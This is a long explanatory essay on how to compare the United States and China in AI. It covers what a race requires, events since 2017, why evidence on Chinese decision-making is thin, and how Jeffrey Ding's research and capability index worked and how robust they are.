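# Comparing the United States and China in AI: the available data, the thin evidence on Chinese decisions, and how researchers work with it

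## What has to be compared before anyone can speak of a race

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials and executives usually say the two are in a race. *Against racing to AGI* (Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) collects examples. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes President Trump telling reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins".

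An AI race, as the term is used here, is a contest in which each side speeds up because it believes the other is trying to get ahead. People can talk of a race without there being one, and Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the dangers of the race story separately from the dangers of an actual race. To show that the United States and China are in a race, an analyst has to know how capable each side's AI is (capability), what each side could build with its chips, money, electricity and people (resources), and what each side is trying to do (intent).

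Capability, resources and intent call for different evidence. Capability is the easiest to observe, because outsiders can run the same tests on American and Chinese models once both are on the market. The usual summary is the capability lag, the time between one country's first model at a given level of ability and the other's. Resources are harder to observe. *Beyond the Benchmarks* (JPMorganChase, 2026) points out that neither the two governments nor their companies have much reason to disclose their progress or constraints, so researchers have to estimate. Intent is harder still, at least on the Chinese side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that scholars must infer it from public messages and successive revisions of rules.

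Commentators often infer one of these from another. When a strong Chinese model comes out, they write that China is racing. When China runs short of chips, some conclude that Beijing has given up on the most advanced systems. Such inferences need evidence of their own. They are not always wrong, since a government that badly wants something will usually spend money on it, and that spending leaves traces.

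### A small gap without a race, and a large one with it

In two imaginary countries, Aria and Borea, Borea's best AI model appears three months after Aria's equivalent. Borea's engineers read the papers that Aria's engineers publish, its firms want cheaper customer service, and its health ministry wants software that can summarise patients' notes. Neither government has changed a budget or a deadline because of the other country, so there is no race despite the three-month lag. If Aria closed its laboratories, Borea would continue at about the same pace, or a little more slowly because its engineers would have fewer papers to read.

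Now suppose that Borea is three years behind. Its leaders become convinced that Aria intends to dominate the world with AI, and they give a single laboratory a third of the country's new electricity supply. Aria's intelligence service reports this, and Aria's companies cut their safety testing from six months to six weeks. The lag is twelve times as long as before, but this time there is a race. It would be a race even if Borea's leaders were wrong about Aria at the start, because each side acts on its belief about the other.

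The question is therefore whether either side would slow down if it learned that the other had stopped, which no ranking of models can show. If Aria hurries because of Borea while Borea pursues something else, the definition doesn't count that as a race. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes the same point: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." It also argues that the existing race is mainly among American companies. Whether this one-sided case describes the United States and China is disputed, though Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability.

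### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The set of frontier models changes quickly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Associated Press reported that it ranked ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released better models.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips supply most of it, and the American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones.

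Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run and test it on their own machines, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only by sending requests to the company that owns it. This difference matters a good deal when comparing models. When Kimi K3 first appeared, people could use it but could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves (Axios, 2026, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*). Much of what the public knew about K3 in those first days therefore came from its maker.

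Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It is a standard technique and often harmless. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled several smaller models from its own R1 and published them. But on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models on a large scale, which Beijing denies. In a comparison of the two countries, distillation makes capability a weaker guide to resources, because a laboratory that has learned from a rival's model may have a very good model without the compute it would have needed to develop one alone.

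Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Americans who argue about a race often treat AGI as the finish line. The usual Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, so a translator may make an industrial policy look like a plan to build AGI.

Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and, since November 2026, the rental of some chips abroad.

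### Who acts on each side

In the United States, a few companies build the frontier models, mostly with private money: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed the AI company xAI. The federal government does not run a frontier laboratory. It regulates the industry, mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the export controls, and it buys AI. The Defense Department's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which also covers the companies' lobbying. Government agencies do not always agree with each other. When the Bureau announced its rule on rented chips in November 2026, it described the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale,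 in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took that wording as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

China has more layers of AI policymaking. The Communist Party leadership sets the direction, the State Council, which is the cabinet, turns it into national plans, and ministries carry these out. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) shows how influence has shifted among government bodies. The Ministry of Science and Technology led after 2017. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, became dominant, and its main concern was controlling online content. After 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, gained influence. Provinces and cities add their own strategies and subsidies, and compete for companies. Liaoning, a north-eastern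 province, aims for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

The models come from firms. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are large technology companies with many other businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series.

With so many actors involved, claims about what "China wants" usually need to name a more specific actor. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule that would have required developers of chatbots and similar systems to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, a standard nobody could meet. Chinese scholars objected in print, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July with the planning body as its second signatory, was much softer. Singer and Sheehan read the whole episode as part of an effort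 to help Chinese companies catch up, which is almost the opposite of what the April draft alone would have suggested, that Beijing was ready to stifle the industry.

### Events since 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). It sets goals for China to be level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also says that China is behind in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. American talk of losing an AI race to China dates from this document. But Singer and Sheehan point out that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI mainly as a set of applications such as face and speech recognition. The plan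 is therefore poor evidence that China wanted AGI, though it is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture them. A month later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it became clear that Chinese developers had fallen behind. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal commentary from that month, explains that the new rules covered less powerful chips and more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and applied to more countries, partly to stop shipments through third parties. The first controls had been less effective than many expected, because Chinese firms had stockpiled chips and Nvidia had designed new ones that complied with the rules.

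In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through problems step by step before answering. Its performance was close to that of the best American models, and JPMorganChase says its release showed that the gap was far narrower than many had thought. The bank adds that R1 let outsiders see more of the underlying competition but did not change it.

The controls have loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, a powerful chip but not the newest, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

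Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek R1. Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model still trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol overall. The weights became public on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Earlier Chinese models had usually been both good and cheap, but K3 was not cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3 with R1 on this point.

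On 16 November 2026, the Bureau released the rule on rented chips, which took effect three days later. Until then, a Chinese company could rent time on American-designed chips in, for example, a Malaysian data centre. The Bureau had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the seller ships nothing to the user. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to computing power above a set threshold, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, according to *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (Jones Day, 2026). The rule matters for measurement as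 well as trade, because Chinese companies could also use chips outside China.

### The order of a comparison

A careful comparison starts with capability, where the evidence is best. It has to specify a date, because rankings can change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth within about two months. It also has to compare released models only with other released models, since either side may have stronger models it hasn't released.

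Resources come next, because they bear on whether a lead is likely to last. The analyst has to convert different chips into a common unit, give a range rather than a single number, and count rented chips along with owned ones. Even then, a national total is only an upper limit on the computing power available to train one model, because chips spread among a dozen companies, and mostly used to answer customers' questions, cannot all be put to that purpose.

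Intent is worth examining only after these comparisons, and only as the intent of a particular body. That means asking who decided, what they ordered, and what else might explain the order. People who start with intent tend to find confirmation everywhere. If they assume China is racing, they can count both a new model and a subsidy for hospital software as steps in the race.

The last thing to establish is whether each side acts in response to the other, which is what makes it a race. The evidence for the United States is fairly direct. Transformer recounts that President Biden's senior staff told reporters in January 2025 that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting there first. The evidence for China is less clear. Beijing loosened its AI rules after ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, as a government in a race might do. But with youth unemployment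 reaching 21.3 per cent in June 2023 and the property market in crisis, it had reason enough to go easy on a promising industry, whatever the Americans were doing.

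## Why evidence on Chinese decisions is thin

Beijing's motives are hard to establish partly because China's disclosure rules do not cover the bodies that matter most. The national rules, in force since 2008, require government offices to release a broad range of material and let citizens request more. *The Increasing Challenge of Obtaining Information from Xi's China* (Brussee and von Carnap, 2024), a study for the Berlin institute MERICS, describes what the rules leave out.

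The disclosure rules apply to administrative bodies but not to organs of the Communist Party, so they do not cover the stage at which leaders choose between options. They also exclude the Cyberspace Administration, which counts as a Party organ although it writes rules that bind companies. The disclosure rules did not require it to publish its April 2023 draft chatbot rule or the objections it received.

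The rules do cover ministries, but do not require them to disclose internal procedures. One directive calls for the authorities to "speak with a uniform voice" to outsiders. A ministry that issues a regulation can therefore withhold the minutes, the rejected drafts and the letters from other ministries. Those papers would be the most useful for judging intent, because they would show which alternatives officials considered and whether anyone mentioned the United States.

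### Counting the missing documents

Brussee and von Carnap counted the State Council's unpublished policy documents by finding gaps in the serial numbers of the published ones. The State Council numbers each document when it issues it, so if numbers 1 to 5 and 7 to 10 are public, number 6 exists but has not been published. By this count, the State Council released 88 per cent of its documents from 2015 but only 68 per cent of those from 2022, the lowest share since 2013. Four of the six provinces in the sample show a similar decline, mostly after 2019.

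The count gives a routine notice the same weight as a plan for the chip industry, and it cannot distinguish documents kept secret from those published late. Before Xi Jinping took power, the State Council took more than two years on average to put a document online. In Xi's first full year, the delay fell to 91 days. If delays have grown again, some of the documents missing for 2022 may have been published since. That would make the end of the decline less steep, but it would hardly explain a fall that began in 2015. In 2023 the State Council also dropped from its working rules the principle of "disclosure as the norm, nondisclosure as the exception", a slogan Xi had popularised.

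The two researchers used citations to study science policy. A Chinese policy document almost always names the higher-level documents that authorise it, even when those are secret. The researchers checked the cited titles against a database of public documents to estimate what share of each field's documents is published. Laws and regulations are published at a high rate, since people have to know a rule to obey it. Few citizens need to read a technology strategy, so officials have more freedom to withhold one. The share of science and innovation documents made public began to fall after 2017.

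Two gaps in what the Ministry of Science and Technology publishes bear directly on AI. The ministry drew up a five-year plan for science and innovation covering 2021 to 2025 and was due to publish it in 2022, but had not done so when the MERICS study came out in February 2024. After 2019 it also stopped publishing the value of its grants for National Key Projects and the names of those who initiated them, so researchers lost a direct source on how much the ministry spends on a given line of AI research.

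Documents also disappear after publication. In July 2023 Brussee and von Carnap ran a script over 3,863 links to documents that Party and state bodies had put online in 2021, and 22 per cent no longer worked. In 11 per cent of cases the whole website did not load, and in another 9 per cent the link had broken when the site changed its structure. Only 2 per cent fitted the pattern of deliberate removal, in which the site works as before but the one document is missing, so the 22 per cent figure does not measure censorship. Some of the lost documents may still be online at other addresses. Whatever the cause, researchers can protect against such losses by saving a copy of a document on the day they find it.

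Courts and the statistics bureau have also become less open. Courts added 63 per cent fewer judgments to the national online database in 2022 than in 2020. The statistics bureau suspended its youth unemployment series after the record figure for June 2023. When it resumed the series in January 2024, it used a new method and reported a much lower rate, 14.9 per cent. Brussee and von Carnap accept that the old measure had severe faults, but they still suspect a political motive for the suspension because of its timing and because the bureau gave no date for resuming the series.

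### Databases and websites closed to foreigners

Some material is public in China but out of reach abroad. CNKI, the largest Chinese academic database, holds journals, theses, conference proceedings and statistical yearbooks. In March 2023 foreign subscribers learned that they would lose access to parts of it. Kyoto University Library (2023) told its readers that doctoral and master's theses would become unavailable on 1 April because of China's rules on sending data abroad, in force since September 2022. The University of California lost theses, yearbooks and census data but had all of them back by April 2024, according to *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (CDL 2024), a notice from the university's digital library. *China's Thickening Information Fog* (Victor 2024) reports that some journals on national security stayed closed. Jonah Victor, a former China analyst at the US Defense Department,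 interviewed specialists in government, universities, the press and business for the article.

Company data have been harder to get back. Wind, the leading supplier of Chinese financial data, began to cut foreign access in 2022. Qichacha and Tianyancha, which compile company registrations, shut out foreign users. Registering with Qichacha requires a Chinese phone number, which is tied to its owner's identity card. Aiqicha, a similar service run by Baidu, still carried a notice in November 2025 that it "temporarily" did not support access from outside the mainland. These services help researchers studying AI find out who owns a company, including whether a state fund holds a stake.

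Access to Chinese government websites is patchier. In November 2025 Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 sites from 14 places, using home internet connections so that the sites would not treat the requests as automated traffic. Ninety-one per cent loaded from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from everywhere else. Brussee estimates that about 10 per cent of the sites block foreigners on purpose. Most of the other failures were time-outs, which Brussee attributes mainly to poor connections deep inside China. These time-outs cluster in particular inland prefectures and are comparatively rare in Xinjiang and Tibet, where one would expect a policy of secrecy to show up first.

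The deliberate blocking does not seem to be centrally ordered either. It is common in Anhui and Henan provinces but rare in most others. The national legislature blocked access to its website from most of the world for three days in May 2024. Brussee argues that Beijing grades local officials on security and on whether their sites load inside China, but not on whether they load abroad, so officials risk nothing by blocking foreigners. Brussee acknowledges that the evidence for this is circumstantial.

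The MERICS study had found 26 per cent of government sites unreachable, but it covered only the 517 most visited sites, which tend to have better connections than a remote county office. The two figures are therefore not evidence that the share doubled in two years.

### The claim that think tanks prompted the closures

In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that American research had helped cause the closures. According to a summary in Taipei Times (2023), unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the Journal that reports using public local data, for instance about cooperation between the military and private organisations, had alarmed senior officials. The Journal named two Washington think tanks, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CSET researchers recalled in Time that the research touched on the Chinese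 military's use of AI and how it hoped to obtain American-designed chips.

Neither think tank could confirm the story firsthand. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) repeats it with the word "reportedly". CSET said in its statement, *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid*, that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, as had many other organisations and university libraries. Readers in Kyoto also lost access to theses, so the measure was not aimed only at the two institutes in Washington.

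The dates also suggest that think tanks were not the main cause. Wind was already cutting foreigners off in 2022, and that spring the State Council told officials to guard against secrets leaking through "data aggregation", in which harmless facts may reveal a secret when combined. An article on the website of China's state secrets administration had raised the same worry in 2018. The think tanks may have sped up a policy that was already on its way.

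The evidence is firmer that researchers can lose access to a source after foreigners use it. After foreign scholars used local population figures as possible evidence of human rights violations in Xinjiang, at least three local governments there took down the reports containing the figures and later reposted them without the sensitive parts. Victor records that other China specialists criticised the two think tanks for citing public sources that Beijing then restricted. He suggests that US intelligence agencies consider protecting fragile public sources as they protect secret ones. That would keep some sources available, but readers cannot check a claim if the author conceals its source, and few China scholars outside the intelligence agencies want to change how they cite.

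### Fewer people to ask

An interviewee in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) considered losing contact with people a bigger problem than losing access to databases. Victor's figures show how much that contact has shrunk. Beijing expelled 18 reporters from three American newspapers in early 2020. The New York Times had 12 correspondents in China in 2008 and two in 2024. In 2022, nearly 40 per cent of foreign correspondents said the authorities had harassed, questioned or detained their sources, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. In 2023, 700 American students went to China, down from 15,000 a year in the early 2010s, so fewer Americans will be able to read Chinese policy documents in the original.

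Scholars faced obstacles even before the pandemic. About a quarter of those who travelled to China for research reported that archives had turned them away, and 9 per cent reported that security officials had approached them. In 2021 Beijing barred MERICS from entering China or dealing with Chinese organisations, so the institute produced its figures on Chinese secrecy, the best available, from outside the country. Chinese academics need their university's approval to travel or to work with foreigners, and since 2020 universities have required it for online events too.

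China revised its anti-espionage law in April 2023, which added to the risk by widening the offence from state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. A document can count as a state secret in China without being marked as one, so a researcher may not know whether it is covered. In the same year, police questioned staff at an American consulting firm and detained staff at another firm that investigates companies for investors. Brussee and von Carnap think the revised law is aimed at people who get around the access limits. A large foreign company can still ask its Chinese subsidiary to look up a shareholder, but the employee who does so may be taking a personal risk.

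Sources inside China have reason to fear that the police will trace them. In 2026 a security researcher found an exposed police platform for tracking foreigners, built for the city of Zhangjiakou. Human Rights in China's May report, HRIC (2026), describes the platform's records on Sophia Yan, a former China correspondent for the Telegraph, which included 78 sightings at one intersection, trips to supermarkets and a chart of her associates. The platform seems to have been a demonstration version, but it contained data on real people.

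Since 2025 the limits have also applied to AI researchers. That year the Wall Street Journal reported that the Chinese authorities had advised leading AI founders and researchers not to visit the United States. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, reported that by May 2026 some people at private firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad. In September *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard, reported that the requirement now extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and outsiders don't know how many researchers are restricted. The State Council did publish its new exit rules, which took effect on 15 September 2026 and allow exit bans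 on citizens who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

The curbs seem meant to stop technology and talent from leaking abroad. They will also hide some government decisions, though that may not be part of their purpose. An engineer who met foreign colleagues at a conference could mention over dinner that the laboratory was short of chips, or that nobody there took AGI seriously. Such conversations will now be less common.

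Fewer people take part in decisions under Xi, which Victor considers perhaps the most important cause. This would remain a problem even if Beijing reopened every database and lifted every travel limit. Foreign diplomats and scholars used to learn a good deal from Chinese academics and senior officials who knew what the leaders were thinking. Many of those contacts no longer know, because policy planning has moved into secretive Party commissions.

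Open information on China has declined since the 2000s and early 2010s, which specialists remember as the best years for it. Researchers today still have far more to work with than the CIA did around 1960. The agency was piecing together conditions in the country from refugees' stories and smuggled newspapers, and it failed to foresee the economic catastrophe of the Great Leap Forward.

### What Americans disclose and what they hide

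American officials conceal their deliberations too. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies can withhold internal advice given before a decision. The act also does not apply to private companies, which build all the American frontier models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, the hardware and the training data. American laboratories keep their best models closed and may have stronger ones they have not announced. American government and military websites block visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong. Victor adds that Beijing justified its limits on American journalists as a response to Washington's limits on Chinese state media.

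More people can force the release of information, or leak it, in the United States than in China. No Chinese laboratory faces a hostile legislature or an independent press at home. Congress questions executives in public, as a Senate committee did with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2023. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI put private emails among its founders on the court record. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta must tell their shareholders every quarter how much they invest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, reporters published accounts of the quarrel within days. Even a dispute between agencies can show in the wording of an announcement, as seems to have happened with the rule on rented chips.

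The American evidence also needs care. American laboratories publish system cards with their new models, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found, but they choose the tests and write the cards themselves. Executives who warn Congress about China often have an interest in what Congress decides.

The imbalance in available evidence can distort a comparison. If an American official says that the country must beat China to AGI, the remark will probably reach a newspaper, while a similar remark by a Politburo member in a closed meeting probably won't. A researcher who counts such statements will find many more American ones, even if the two leaderships think alike. So the shortage of Chinese statements about a race is only weak evidence that China isn't racing, and it isn't evidence that China is racing in secret.

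### What China publishes

China is in some ways more open than the United States about the models themselves. Most of its leading AI companies release their models' weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes a diverse group of Chinese developers that do this. Many also publish technical papers. Regulators release draft rules for comment, and the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish prospectuses before they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Public tenders and the official register of approved models provide further information.

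Even when developers publish a model's weights, they usually keep the training data, the data preparation methods and the training code private, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out. Published weights also don't show how many chips the developer has. But they do provide reasonably good evidence of what a Chinese model can do.

The companies have commercial reasons for this openness, which wins them trust and users abroad, though they give up some revenue. It also suits the government. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes support for open weights as a hedge against American export bans. The openness could end if these interests change. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed to require licences for exporting the weights and core technology of the most advanced models,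 including those with at least two trillion parameters, a size that Kimi K3 exceeds. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source work could receive automatic licences. The proposal was open for public comment until 15 November, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Observers have expected Beijing to close the models since DeepSeek released R1, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted in August that the releases had continued.

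Analysts of China therefore have plenty of material about the results of decisions, such as models, regulations and share offerings, but very little about how those decisions were made. Brussee and von Carnap describe this as a "curated" information space, in which many sources stay open because they serve a political interest. They expect Beijing to keep publishing its big plans but reveal less about their messy execution, which could lead foreigners to overrate the plans. For example, a foreigner could read an ambitious AI strategy online but find no record that a local office spent the money on something else.

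The licensing proposal shows how much is public and what is missing. Its text is available, and so is the commerce ministry's case for it, which Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* relays in English. According to CNAS (2026), the ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai months earlier to discuss curbs on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release. The public knows about that meeting only because Reuters reported it. The October draft is much milder. Perhaps the companies talked the ministry out of a ban, another ministry objected, or nobody had ever seriously intended one. The official documents do not explain which of these happened.

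## How Oxford's AI governance researchers have studied China

Outsiders cannot watch Chinese officials make decisions, but they can read what Chinese ministries, companies and scholars publish. A group at Oxford has studied China through such publications since 2017, when the university's Governance of AI Program began. Allan Dafoe, who taught the international politics of AI at Oxford, founded the program's successor, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in 2018 within the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI became an independent non-profit in 2021. China is one of several subjects it studies, and most of its research concerns the threats that general-purpose AI may pose to security.

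Jeffrey Ding led the work on China while writing a doctorate at Oxford, and continued it as a professor at George Washington University. His method costs little and uses no secret sources, so other researchers can copy it. He also shows enough of his work for them to find his mistakes.

### Finding the texts and comparing the plans

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) set out to correct four beliefs: that Chinese AI planning began with the State Council's 2017 plan, that the central government ran everything, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the report draws on Ding's own translations, figures on each country's capabilities, and conversations with people who had consulted with Chinese companies and institutions.

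To challenge the belief about ethics and safety, Ding translated passages from a November 2017 book by scholars from the technology company Tencent and a research institute under the industry ministry. One chapter discusses the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers had drawn up in California that year, and calls for "strong regulations". Another describes a competition in which the United States is defending its lead and China is moving from "running after" to "setting the pace". These passages are good evidence of what a company and a state institute were willing to publish, but they don't show what any minister ordered.

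Translation also affects how numbers are understood. English-language reports had described the 2017 plan's industry targets as market sizes, but the Chinese term means gross output, which also counts sales from one industry to another. Ding compared the 2020 target of 150 billion yuan with an estimate of about 15 billion for 2017 and concluded that Beijing wanted tenfold growth in three years. He acknowledged that the State Council might have started from a different estimate. He then compared the 2025 gross output target with forecasts of the global AI market's size, although he had just distinguished between the two measures.

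Ding then compared the 2017 AI plan with earlier plans. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft the science plan of 2006, and they quarrelled so badly that prominent scientists attacked the draft in the journal Nature. Ding found signs of similar quarrels over AI. An earlier AI plan had given four agencies a mandate, while the 2017 plan put the implementing office under the science ministry. When the office opened, 15 bodies were involved in it. He also looked at biotechnology, a national priority since the 1980s. China discovered only 2.5 per cent of the world's new drug molecules from 2007 to 2015, compared with 56.3 per cent for the United States. This suggests that a national plan can lead to more funding and new laboratories without making the country a leader in the field, although Ding noted that AI, unlike biotechnology, already had rich private companies behind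 it. With only one or two past cases, the conclusion depends a good deal on which ones the analyst picks, and high-speed rail would have made China's planning look more successful.

Ding found some evidence that China reacts to American advances. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and two professors who advised on the State Council's plan called the match a "Sputnik moment". Chinese web searches for AI jumped after the match, and again when the Obama administration published its first AI report that October. Ding suggested, as a reasonable hypothesis, that China saw AI partly as a contest with the United States, but warned in a footnote that Americans tend to assume others read events as they do. China could also have been startled by American successes without racing against the United States.

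### Four drivers and one score

Ding assessed capability by dividing AI development into four drivers: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial ecosystem. He looked for measurable proxies for each driver and expressed them as shares of the world total, which the table gives in per cent.

| Driver | Proxy | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4 | 50 |
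| Hardware | Funding of makers of FPGAs, a reprogrammable chip, 2017 | 7.6 | 42.4 |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1 | 26.2 |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference, 2015 | 20.5 | 48.4 |
| Commercial ecosystem | Number of AI companies, 2017 | 23 | 42 |
| Commercial ecosystem | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6 | 43.4 |
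| Commercial ecosystem | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48 | 38 |

Ding averaged the proxies within each driver and then averaged the four drivers with equal weights. This gives (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1 for China and (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5 for the United States. The published AI Potential Index rounds these scores to 17 and 33, and Ding based his statement that China had about half of America's AI capabilities on them.

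Ding tested the choice to weight the drivers equally. Qi Lu, then a senior executive at Baidu, had argued that data matters most, which would favour China. Ding calculated that the two countries would draw level only if data counted for over four times as much as each other driver. The figure is actually about five and a quarter, because the scores are equal when 48.5 + 20w = 124.6 + 5.5w, where w is the weight on data. Ding's own equation gives the same result, but he rounded down while solving it.

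The proxies can also be tested, because the report gives alternative figures for several of them. Ding's testimony at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) provides another. The 2018 index had counted a broad group as "AI experts", but Ding now called them practitioners, people able to apply existing AI packages. A narrower count put 2 per cent of the world's experts in China and 41 per cent in the United States. Recalculating the index with these alternatives gives the following scores.

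| Change to the index | China | United States | China as a share of the US score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 32.5 | 53% |
| Narrow count of AI experts | 15.7 | 34.4 | 46% |
| Rival estimate of investment in AI companies | 19.3 | 33.2 | 58% |
| Share of the top 500 supercomputers as the only hardware proxy | 23.6 | 29.4 | 80% |
| Rival investment estimate and supercomputers together | 25.8 | 30.0 | 86% |
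| No data driver | 16.2 | 41.5 | 39% |

The United States stays ahead in every row, so the ranking was fairly reliable. The "about half" estimate was less reliable, since reasonable choices move it from under two-fifths to more than four-fifths. The rows that include supercomputers give China a generous score, because Ding had excluded those machines on the ground that their use for AI was speculative. But even the choice of year for one figure could change the score. China's share of startup funding was 11.3 per cent in 2016 and 48 per cent in 2017, and using the 2016 figure would have cut China's score to 14.

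A reader who sees only the final score also cannot tell where data were missing. Ding found no figure for the American share of the world's data, so he used phones as a proxy. The two countries' phone percentages imply different world totals, though correcting this lowers China's score by less than half a point. The index also omits an important difference in hardware. None of the ten top Chinese chipmakers specialised in graphics processors, the chips best suited to training AI, while four of the ten top American ones did. Averaging is a further problem because it lets a surplus of one thing make up for a lack of another. A country with all the world's data and nothing else would score 25, well above China, even though it could not train any models.

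Ding called the index a "first cut" and soon stopped relying on one number. In his 2019 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he complained that "AI" could mean anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms. A House subcommittee had warned of China's growing AI investment, but the only evidence it cited was China's spending on all research. Ding proposed comparing the countries separately by inputs and outputs (such as money and papers), layers of the industry (from basic software to finished products), and branches of AI (such as face recognition). China led in face recognition patents, for example, while American developers maintained 66 per cent of the world's open-source AI software and Chinese developers 13 per cent. These comparisons are harder to quote than a single score, but they show more clearly where each country is ahead.

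### ChinAI and the choice of what to translate

Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, has published English translations of Chinese writing on AI roughly weekly since 2018. It had over 4,000 subscribers within about a year. One issue, *The State of Large Model Governance in China*, features a 2023 Chinese report on how to govern large models. Readers who can afford to pay support the newsletter, and everyone gets the same content.

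The newsletter makes up for an imbalance discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019). The best Chinese AI researchers read English, but their Western counterparts generally cannot read Chinese. Ding described an essay in which Zhou Zhihua, a computer scientist at Nanjing University, argued that researchers should not even attempt some kinds of strong AI. It had appeared in an influential outlet of China's main computing society, yet nobody in Ding's circle had looked at it before his group went searching. Finding it changed his mind about how much such discussion there might be in China. Translation is especially useful for correcting such assumptions, because one text is enough to disprove the claim that nobody in China is making a particular argument.

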